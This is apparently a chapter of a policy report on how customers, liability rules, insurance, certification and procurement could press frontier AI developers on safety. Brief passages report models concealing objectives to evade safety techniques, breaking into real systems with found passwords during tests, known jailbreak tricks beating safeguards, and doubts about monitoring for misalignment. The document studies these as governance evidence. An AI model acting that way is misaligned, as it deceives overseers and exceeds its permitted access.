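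The hospital group would pay even less than $20,000 for a safer developer, because it would suffer the same damage whichever developer it chose. If thieves steal a model and use it to shut down the power grid, hospitals that use a competitor's model lose power too. Changing developers lowers the group's own risk only if losing its $5 million makes the careless developer behave differently or do less business. The group might even be worse off as a customer, since the developer could argue that the cap covers the group's claim, which it couldn't argue against a non-customer.

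### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's business terms limit what it owes a customer to a year's fees, but it was much more forthcoming about the risks with people buying its shares. In its October 2026 prospectus, it warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company shared this concern. It said that increasingly autonomous systems could do harm at scale without anyone intervening. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their safety might decline.

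Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that its success depended largely on building the best models, and that the models' abilities might advance faster than it could develop and check the safety measures to match. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

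Reporters called these warnings among the most extreme ever given to investors. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as routine, and downplayed both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, because companies list everything that might go wrong so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. But the prospectus is good evidence that the company has thought about catastrophic losses and knows that it may not be able to cover them. Anthropic wrote that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity to cover them. A supplier that believes this has an obvious reason to keep a low liability cap in its contracts.

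Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms only where they might become costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. His examples are mostly everyday harms, such as doctors losing skills because they rely on an algorithm. The statement could also include catastrophic risks, but a hospital that read it before signing a contract would still have no financial reason to act on the risks to strangers.

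### What insurers exclude and what they sell

If insurers covered AI disasters, they would have to price the risk, and a developer with better security might pay a lower premium. So far, insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Adding the broadest one to a company's general liability policy removes coverage for injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. An executive at the broker Aon told the paper that insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with an AI mistake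 that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in its initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year in San Francisco, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. These products could make deployment-level safety cheaper. A hospital with an audited note-taking system might pay a lower premium, and the insurer would have its own money at stake in the audit, unlike an auditor that only collects a fee. But the policies have coverage limits, and they mostly cover harms that a customer would notice and complain about.

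Developers can buy little insurance for themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3 percent of the disaster in the example. A year later, Anthropic told investors that its existing policies might not give it "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also disclosed uncapped indemnities and the rising cost of insuring its directors (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

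### Making the developer pay

Buyers would not need to care about harm to strangers if the law made developers pay for the risk of it. A careless developer would have higher costs and would lose price-sensitive customers to its competitors. In the example, though, the full expected loss is only $10 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's sales in the year to September 2026. No hospital would change developers over that. If the annual chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 100, the developer would owe $1 billion a year, about 3 percent of sales, and customers might begin to notice. Liability would therefore probably work more through the developer's own decisions than through its customers' choices.

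One proposal is **mandatory insurance**, like car insurance for drivers. The insurer would have money at stake, and it could inspect the developer before agreeing to cover it, which a hospital can't do. But a government can't usefully require more cover than anyone will sell. If it required $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout for the $100 billion disaster would be $100,000 a year, and the other 99 percent of the damage would not affect the premium. The insurer would care much more about accidents costing up to $1 billion. Mandatory insurance may still help, because some precautions against moderate accidents, such as limiting what an AI agent can reach, also make disasters less likely. It would help less with disasters that no smaller accidents precede.

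The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses uninsurable risk in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because no court could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, he proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done far more, the developer would pay for both the harm and the risk it had imposed on everyone.

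Suppose there are 100 such near misses for every $100 billion disaster. If a court charged the developer an extra $1 billion for each near miss, the developer would pay the full expected cost of the disaster in advance, in amounts a large company could afford. It would then have a reason to prevent near misses and, one hopes, the disaster as well.

This is the cleverest of the proposals, and perhaps the hardest to carry out. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would relax that requirement. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages will seldom be constitutional, and a $1 billion award for $10 million in damage would be a hundred times. The argument about probabilities would move into the courtroom, where someone would have to decide whether the right number of near misses was 100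 or 10,000. Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed look like the kind of incident Weil has in mind, and the company might have been less open about them if each could have cost it $1 billion.

A third model is **a shared liability pool**, as used in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant carries its own insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The total is about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. The plant's insurance also covers its suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which one made the faulty valve. Under a similar rule for AI, a patient wouldn't have to choose between suing the hospital, Epic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

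The pool also gives nuclear operators a reason to monitor one another, since each could have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects their plants. This mutual monitoring may be the pool's most attractive feature for AI, because developers can recognize a careless competitor better than any customer can.

However, a pool of the same size would cover only 16 percent of a $100 billion disaster. The United States has more than 90 reactors to share the cost, but only a handful of frontier developers. If six of them split the $100 billion, each would owe nearly $17 billion, and the weaker ones might go bankrupt just when the others needed their contributions. A developer outside the country, or one that gives its weights away, might never join. The nuclear law also limits the industry's total liability, which critics consider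 a subsidy. Setting too low a limit for AI would repeat the problem with the contracts on a larger scale.

All three schemes need a legislature or the courts to act. Buyers could take the smaller step of asking for a higher cap that applies only if the developer breaks a specific promise, such as to finish an agreed set of tests before release. The buyer could then claim without waiting for a disaster. If the chance of a breach were 1 in 50 a year, an agreed payment of $5 million would be worth $100,000 a year to the buyer, 200 times the value of the ordinary cap in the example.

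### Zero retention and the monitoring of misuse

Large customers did bargain hard in 2026 over one of Anthropic's safety measures, because they wanted less of it.

Some businesses had *zero data retention* agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts and Claude's answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping both for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. The rule overrode the existing agreements and applied on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

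Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. A spy might ask for one harmless-looking piece of a cyberattack at a time. Software that checks each request without keeping it will probably miss both. Anthropic said that it would delete nearly everything after 30 days, and that its staff could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing.

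The customers' objections were reasonable too. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will read their documents, and a bank may have to change its contracts and notify its customers before another company can store their data. The rule also became a commercial problem for Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that the company discusses Fable's data retention among the risks to investors on page 49 of its prospectus.

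On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). A customer can now store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search recent conversations for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, or stolen passwords. If they find any, they alert the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee needs to look. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay for their own storage.

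More than 100 customers helped to design the system. They included a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks, and Anthropic says it talked to a quarter of the Fortune 100. This is strong evidence that organised buyers can change what a frontier developer does. It also fits the theory, because the customers were large, they could use another model, and the change protected their own data.

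They also won a temporary exemption that let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. That system reached public beta in late November, so for up to three months Anthropic let some customers use these models without the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary in June. The 30-day rule still applied to other businesses, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic may have judged that well-known banks were unlikely to launch cyberattacks, which seems fair, but criminals who stole a bank's password could use its account to launch one.

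The new system is probably safer than zero retention. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Monitoring across requests has a better chance of catching such an attack. Customers also have a selfish reason to want this monitoring, because it can catch their own agents breaking into systems they were not meant to access.

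It may still be weaker than the June rule where the customer's interests differ from the public's. A bank that learns of an intruder will want to stop him, but a software company that resells Claude may be less eager to investigate an alert about one of its best clients. An attacker who spreads his work across several companies' accounts may also be harder to spot when each company holds its own records. Amazon runs the monitoring on its Bedrock service and Google runs it on its cloud, so Anthropic depends on them to do it properly.

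Anthropic would have found it hard to keep its rule if no other developer had one, because a bank that disliked the rule could move to a developer that kept less data. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, so losing customers this way was less of a threat. If both companies also required customers to report what they found after each alert, customers would gain little by switching between them. Anthropic's standard terms already oblige customers to answer reasonable questions about their use of Claude, so it would not have to add much to require these reports.

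## ISO/IEC 42001 and other certificates as a condition of purchase

A buyer that can't get a safety promise into a developer's standard contract can still ask for a certificate. This is an easy request to make, because the developer has often paid for the audit already. The best-known certificate for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hold. Anda Bologa, writing in 2026 for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, called it AI's "first global trust mark".

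An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a *management-system certificate*, which means an auditor has confirmed that an organisation follows set procedures. The auditor does not certify the product.

### What the standard requires

Two standards bodies in Geneva, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. India has since adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). A company that wants the certificate has to:

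- decide which of its activities the management system covers
- write an AI policy and make someone responsible for the system
- set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones
- assess the risks, including what foreseeable misuse could do to individuals and societies
- choose controls that reduce those risks, and have management accept whatever risk remains
- keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds wrong

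An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as a process for reporting concerns and logs of what a system does in use. A company can leave out any control if it gives its reasons in a *statement of applicability*. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

Suppose one developer decides never to release a model that gives useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and another decides to release such a model as long as it refuses most requests for that help. Both could earn the certificate if they followed their own rules and kept the paperwork.

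### Who does the audits

Private firms such as Schellman, BSI and A-LIGN do the audits, rather than ISO itself, and the company that wants the certificate chooses and pays the auditor. National accreditation bodies check these firms. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for firms that audit AI management systems. Under the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body, a certifier may teach public courses only if the material is generic. It may also look at a client before the audit, but only to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. These limits are presumably meant to stop a firm from designing a client's procedures and then approving its own work.

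The first audit has two stages. The auditor reads the company's documents, then checks whether employees follow them. Shorter surveillance audits follow in each of the next two years, and a full recertification in the third, as IAS's *Section 9* (2021) sets out. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. A frontier developer may release several models between audits.

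Some European certifiers were issuing certificates that lasted only one year, to make sure the client paid for the next visit. In March 2026 European Accreditation told them, in *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle*, that this did not conform to the rules.

### Who holds it, and for what

A certificate's *scope* is the part of the organisation that the auditor looked at. The company chooses the scope, which can be small. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a single department can qualify, and so can a new company that is not yet fully operating. Buyers therefore need to know the scope before they can learn much from the certificate.

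- OpenAI's is the broadest of the three. It covers "consumer and business AI products and models", according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, and it treats OpenAI both as a producer of AI and as a provider.
- Anthropic got its certificate in January 2025, from Schellman. Anthropic (2025) described it as covering "our AI management system" and did not list products. A help page from Anthropic includes it among the credentials for its commercial products, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard without giving a scope.
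- Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. These are products. Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, is not on the list.

Companies that sell AI developers' models to buyers also hold certificates. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the certificate for Microsoft's office assistant in March 2025, and Microsoft later got another for Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry. AWS's certificate initially covered four services, including Bedrock, through which it sells Claude. A hospital that buys Claude through Microsoft or AWS could collect two certificates, one from Anthropic and one from the cloud company. The cloud company's certificate would cover how that company manages its AI services, and is not evidence of how Anthropic trained the model or guards the original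 weights.

### How often buyers require it

The claim that customers now demand ISO/IEC 42001 certification comes mostly from firms that sell it. *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certifier DQS, reports that buyers "increasingly" ask AI vendors to demonstrate documented governance, but gives no numbers. Bologa thinks the certificate reassures nervous corporate customers. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that they refuse to buy without it.

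The material developers show buyers is weak but more neutral evidence, because developers have good reason to display what customers ask for. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which audits cover each business product. It has columns for SOC 2 and two ISO standards on security and privacy, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers start a security review, also names the security and privacy certificates but not ISO/IEC 42001. If many customers were refusing to sign without that certificate, OpenAI would probably make it easier to find.

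Some certificates are a legal condition of purchase. Texas agencies may buy cloud services only from vendors with the state's own security certificate, TX-RAMP. Anthropic obtained one for its Claude products in April 2026. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026) focuses on keeping each customer's data separate and out of training. The law makes buyers ask about the protection of their own data.

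A count of public tenders would settle the matter better than any of this. It would have to separate tenders that exclude bidders without ISO/IEC 42001 from those that give a few points for it or merely mention it. Until somebody publishes one, the safest guess is that the certificate helps to close a sale more often than it decides who may bid. (Whether buyers read such documents at all is a question for the next section.)

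### Inside a certificate

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, is a typical example. It gives the company's name, a certificate number, an issue date of 21 October 2025 and an expiry date three years later. It applies to the management system "as defined by the scope" and cites version 1.2 of the company's statement of applicability. A buyer would have to request that statement separately to learn which controls the company left out.

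A certificate like this contains no test results, so a buyer can draw conclusions about developer-level safety only from the standard it is based on. OpenAI's certificate is the best example to examine because its scope includes models.

**Dangerous abilities.** The standard requires a company to assess how foreseeable misuse of its systems could affect society, and helping someone make a biological weapon is a foreseeable misuse. But the guidance on social harms lists topics such as misinformation, access to loans, biased criminal justice and the environment, and does not mention weapons. The company must also define how it tests its systems, but it chooses the tests and the passing score.

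**Model weights.** The guidance gives "model stealing" as one example of a security threat that a company should identify. Companies can leave guidance out without explaining why. The guidance also doesn't set a level of protection, so a developer could comply whether its defences would stop a foreign intelligence service or only a casual attempt by an employee.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to document a deployment plan and make sure that "appropriate requirements" are met before release. The guidance suggests these could include performance targets and management sign-off. If tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities, managers could accept the remaining risk in writing and release the model anyway.

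The buyer would therefore learn that OpenAI has a process for each of these subjects, or a written reason for not having one, but not what the processes found. Auditors sometimes state this limit more bluntly than their clients do. Anthropic's announcement presented its certificate as independent validation of a framework that included "rigorous testing and monitoring". EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google Cloud, issued under an older quality standard, carries a warning that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company.

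### What older certificates changed

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but researchers have studied two older standards with the same structure.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly a thousand Californian companies, some of which had adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard and similar ones that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They also became more likely to report no injuries that qualified for workers' compensation, but their total injury costs did not change. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching can't fully rule this out as an explanation for the differences. Even if certification did cause them, the benefits were clearest in sales, which customers directly influenced, and weak for workers' injuries, which most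 customers would never hear about.

ISO 14001 is the equivalent standard for environmental management. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that certified plants that used the standard in their daily work improved their environmental performance more than those that had done the minimum, although both could show customers the same certificate.

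Customers seem to influence how closely certified suppliers follow a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed Chinese companies with ISO 9000 certificates and found that they followed the standard more faithfully when their customers cared about it, checked on them and seemed likely to punish failures. The companies were describing their own behavior, so they may have overstated their compliance. But the results agree with the Gap study, in which audits had much more effect once a factory believed it could lose the customer.

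### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor has some stake in the outcome of a certification audit if the client can hire a different auditor next time. This weakens the argument that certification deserves trust because the auditor is a third party. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* nonetheless describes the certifier as having "no stake in the outcome", and distinguishes certification from an internal audit and from a customer's audit of its supplier.

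Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers took 473 factories and left about half of them under the usual system. For the others they made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned the auditors at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
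- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by incompetence. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, even though many of them also worked under the usual system with the same equipment.

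The factories with honest auditors then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations overall, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The factories had a strong reason to cut pollution because the regulator could fine them or shut them down.

The trial can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect. It also took place in a badly corrupted market, whereas nobody has shown that AI auditors are writing false reports, and firms like Schellman could lose their accreditation if they did. Still, the trial is the best evidence that "independent" audits can be close to worthless when the audited company controls the auditor's income, and that fairly cheap changes can fix this.

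The scheme would need some adjustment for AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading by taking a second one, but a second AI auditor would be rereading the same company records. The pool of auditors is also small. Schellman certified Anthropic and IBM, and it also audited AWS, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*. If a lottery assigned Schellman to audit OpenAI for a year, the firm might still be lenient in the hope of selling OpenAI other services later. Banning auditors from doing other work for the same developer would help, as would a few surprise repeat inspections by a different firm.

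### Evidence about the developer itself

Buyers can get better evidence on developer-level safety than ISO/IEC 42001 provides, and some of it is free.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights, uses its assessments in deciding whether to deploy a model, and manages risks from its internal use of models. These are almost exactly the subjects a buyer can't learn about from the certificate. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

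As with the ISO standard, the developer writes its own rules, and it can redact trade secrets. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company with Anthropic's sales. But anyone can read the framework and compare it with a competitor's, and a buyer could strengthen it by adding a contract term that lets the buyer cancel if the developer breaks the published framework.

Outside tests of the model itself give buyers another kind of information. In November 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. The US testers found that publicly known tricks got past the safeguards in most cases. Anthropic received its ISO certificate two months later. A company can manage its risks in an orderly way and still have safeguards that fail, but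 a buyer would have learned of these failures only from the tests. Such results go out of date with the next model, and governments don't publish all of them.

A review of the developer's reasoning goes deeper. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of a claim in Anthropic's risk report. The claim was that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR thought this was probably right, but attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of what the models could do and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

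METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than it did to outsiders. A bank relying on the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. A buyer can't produce this kind of finding itself, and a management-system audit isn't designed to. The finding also depended on Anthropic giving METR access, which Anthropic could refuse next time.

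An Illinois law will remove some of that discretion. It is the first American state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Buyers will not need to negotiate for these audits, but they may still have to negotiate access to the details. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the results from Gujarat are a reason to read the reports sceptically.

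AIUC-1 is the standard behind the insurance that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells for AI agents. It is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 but sets stricter requirements for the product. The certificate lasts one year, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months. The standard also covers cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse carried out with an agent. A hospital could sensibly require AIUC-1 for a system that books appointments or orders supplies. But the hospital would learn little about the developer's overall safety practices, since the tests concern only the agent it is buying.

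IEEE 3119, published in 2025 by the engineers' association IEEE, is a standard for buyers and does not lead to a certificate. It guides public agencies through defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring the system afterwards. It could help an agency that would otherwise accept a vendor's certificate because its staff didn't know what else to ask for. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues say many federal agencies are in this position.

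### The case for asking anyway

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can concede nearly all of this and still think that buyers should ask for it, because of the records and procedures it requires. A certified developer has to keep its risk assessments, put someone in charge, and record that management accepted the remaining risks. Investigators can later examine these records. The developer is also expected to give staff a way to report concerns, such as a release they think is reckless, and the guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals.

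The argument works well for a small note-taking software company that has never put anyone in charge of AI. It is weaker for the frontier developers, which already had much of what certification requires. Anthropic described its certificate as building on existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. SB 53 also now requires the largest developers to have a framework, whether or not a customer asks for one.

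Certificates might also lead to stricter demands later. FedRAMP's new route from a SOC 2 report to a higher class of certificate is an example, but only because FedRAMP gave vendors a deadline. When the EU needed a standard for companies that sell high-risk AI, the European standards bodies wrote a separate one, published in July 2026, rather than simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Bologa notes that the two overlap but are not interchangeable. The Pentagon's suspension of outside assessments doesn't suggest that requirements naturally get tougher either.

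A better use of the certificate would be to check specific safety promises, which the standard already allows. A certified company has to identify what its customers and other interested parties require and decide which of those requirements to handle through its management system. The guidance also lists contracts among the things that should inform the company's AI policy. If a large customer's contract required the developer to finish an agreed set of dangerous-capability tests before each release, the developer could bring that promise within the system, and the auditor could then check every year whether the developer had kept it. The contract should also require the developer to include the promise in the system's scope, because otherwise the developer may leave it out. The customer would get an inspection of developer-level safety for little more than the cost of an audit the developer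 already buys, though it would first have to persuade the developer to make the promise.

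## Interviews and surveys: how buyers actually choose AI vendors

A buyer can ask an AI developer for a safety promise only if someone on the buyer's staff knows about the purchase, knows what to ask, and has the authority to delay the deal. Researchers who interviewed buyers found that many organisations have no such person.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study, draws on 23 hours of interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, mostly from IT or innovation departments. The researchers let the employees describe risks in their own words, so the answers show which risks buyers think of without prompting. They found the cities through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. Employees in the smaller cities felt less prepared, so the average American city is probably less prepared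 than the study suggests.

### AI that arrives without a tender

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal tender, the process in which a public body publishes its requirements, vendors bid, staff score the bids, and the winner negotiates a contract. Yet most proposals for better AI purchasing add something to that process, such as an extra question for bidders.

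Cities can buy cheap tools without a tender because they concentrate their checks on expensive purchases. Below a certain price, an employee can often buy software with a government payment card without telling anyone. The price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do, so a rule that is reasonable for office furniture is less suitable for AI. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. An IT leader in another city said his department could barely see what other departments bought below the limit.

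Donated software can also bypass the checks. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how Palantir gave the New Orleans police free software for deciding where to send officers. Because no money changed hands, the city council did not have to approve the deal, and its members did not know about it. The public found out in 2018.

Some cities "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed. They avoid running their own tender, but they often have to accept the other government's terms.

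Vendors also add AI to software that a city already uses. Employees in several cities told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to switch off these features in essential software. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but video-call software is easier to replace than an office suite.

Britain and the EU have much the same problem. *It's Just a Wild, Wild West* (2026), by Hudig, Kallina and Singh, draws on interviews with 16 people about public purchasing of AI. Most were advisers, researchers or former officials, so the study is better evidence of how experts see the system than of what serving buyers do. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study, AI enters public bodies through software updates, products such as vehicles and traffic lights, and pilot projects. A public body can keep a pilot small enough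 to avoid a tender, then extend it indefinitely without a proper evaluation.

Other organisations have found the same pattern. Access Now's *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026) describes algorithmic systems entering aid agencies "mostly by the backdoor". The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), which works on public purchasing, lists free pilots, grants and university partnerships among the routes into government. StateScoop reported that off-the-shelf products dominate, including the chatbots that Google and Microsoft bundle with their office software.

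When a city gets a chatbot with its office software, it has no competing bids to compare and no chance to negotiate.

### Answers that buyers can't judge

Even a buyer who runs a tender may not know how to judge vendors' replies. One privacy specialist worked for a city that asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy, but nobody there could say what a good score would be. A purchasing specialist in the same study said she didn't know what the risks of AI were. In another case, a city bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor whether it might give residents false information.

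This weakness predates the current generation of chatbots. In 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, held workshops with vendors and buyers. Some vendors complained that competitors picked whichever performance measure made their product look best. The forum's paper, *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems*, warned that buyers might not know which measures mattered. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, concluded that such buyers have no hope of comparing systems meaningfully.

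Private companies seem to be little better at this. In March 2026 techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, held a half-day workshop for vendors, purchasing staff, lawyers and risk managers. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (techUK, 2026) reports that buyers rarely ask for model cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's uses, tests and limits. The main reason it gives is that most purchasing staff can't interpret them. One workshop is thin evidence, and techUK did not count how many buyers ask. But techUK also called vendors' disclosures "largely inadequate", and an association that represents vendors has little reason to invent that criticism.

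Frontier developers usually publish these cards for their main models, so a buyer doesn't have to request one. The cards are also the most likely place for a customer to find results from tests for dangerous abilities. A purchasing manager who can't interpret the card for a note-taking tool is unlikely to notice that a frontier model's card leaves out a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons.

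*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what vendors tell buyers. It examines the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, which has 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 completed sheets on a three-point scale. They also volunteered in the coalition, which gave them good access but may have made them more sympathetic to it.

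Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Of the 39 sheets, 22 contained little or no relevant information about training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, which another company could have repeated. When asked about performance, one vendor instead said its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent.

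The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable list, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. Some buyers don't mind, including a city finance specialist who said they cared only whether the AI solved their problem, not how it worked. Others wanted details about training data and bias, but the coalition mostly checked the sheets for completeness, not accuracy.

Some vendors could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and did not know what data those models were trained on. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, and none was a frontier developer. Questions about the underlying model therefore tend to reach only a small company that doesn't know the answer and has little power to get it.

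The Open Contracting Partnership (2024) argued that public buyers should not try to act as "(mini) AI safety institutes", because they lack the skills and are not regulators, and because companies would step in with standards that suited themselves. This seems right about testing, since nobody expects a school to test the safety of the toys it buys. It is a weaker objection to buyers asking whether someone competent has done the tests.

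### Refusals, and who can say no

Vendors often refused the cities' requests, including some modest ones. City employees asked whether a model's training data included copyrighted material, whether the vendor would train on the city's own data, and how accuracy differed between groups of people. Vendors frequently replied that this information was their intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues found many more stories of unhelpful vendors than of helpful ones.

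One of these refusals would be good for developer-level safety. Vendors often denied cities access to their models, including the weights. A frontier developer should refuse that request, because each city with a copy would be another place thieves could steal it from. Demands for openness can conflict with demands for security, and a buyer without much expertise may not realise it.

When a vendor refused to share information, the outcome depended largely on who had the authority to stop the purchase. In one city, a written policy required an AI review and did not accept "proprietary" as an answer to basic questions. When a vendor gave that answer about its model's performance, the official in charge, whom the study calls Rebecca, rejected the product. Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. The sportswear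 company Active had a similar problem because the people who checked its factories did not attend the meetings where colleagues placed the orders.

Rebecca's policy made her city's threat to walk away more believable because she did not have to persuade the department that wanted the software. It cost almost nothing to adopt. But it helped only before the city signed, and several employees elsewhere regretted terms they had accepted before they could use the product. One city had trouble reaching its vendor, then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

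Companies may appoint a chief AI officer without giving that person much authority. In *Chief AI Officers are now a common sight in businesses*, Hale (2026) reports on a study that found these executives often have little independent responsibility. If a chief AI officer can't block a purchase, a developer has little reason to worry about what that officer thinks of its safety tests.

### What company surveys measure

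Surveys reach more buyers than interviews do, but most come from firms that sell news, research or services to the same industry, and the respondents usually volunteer. The surveys are most useful for finding out what companies pay attention to.

In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 169 people at organisations with at least 100 employees, and 83 of them had the final say on buying AI. It asked what concerned them most about letting a model's developer run the software that coordinates their AI agents. The most common answer, chosen by 28 percent, was losing the flexibility to use other models and tools (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Another 16 percent chose being locked in to one vendor.

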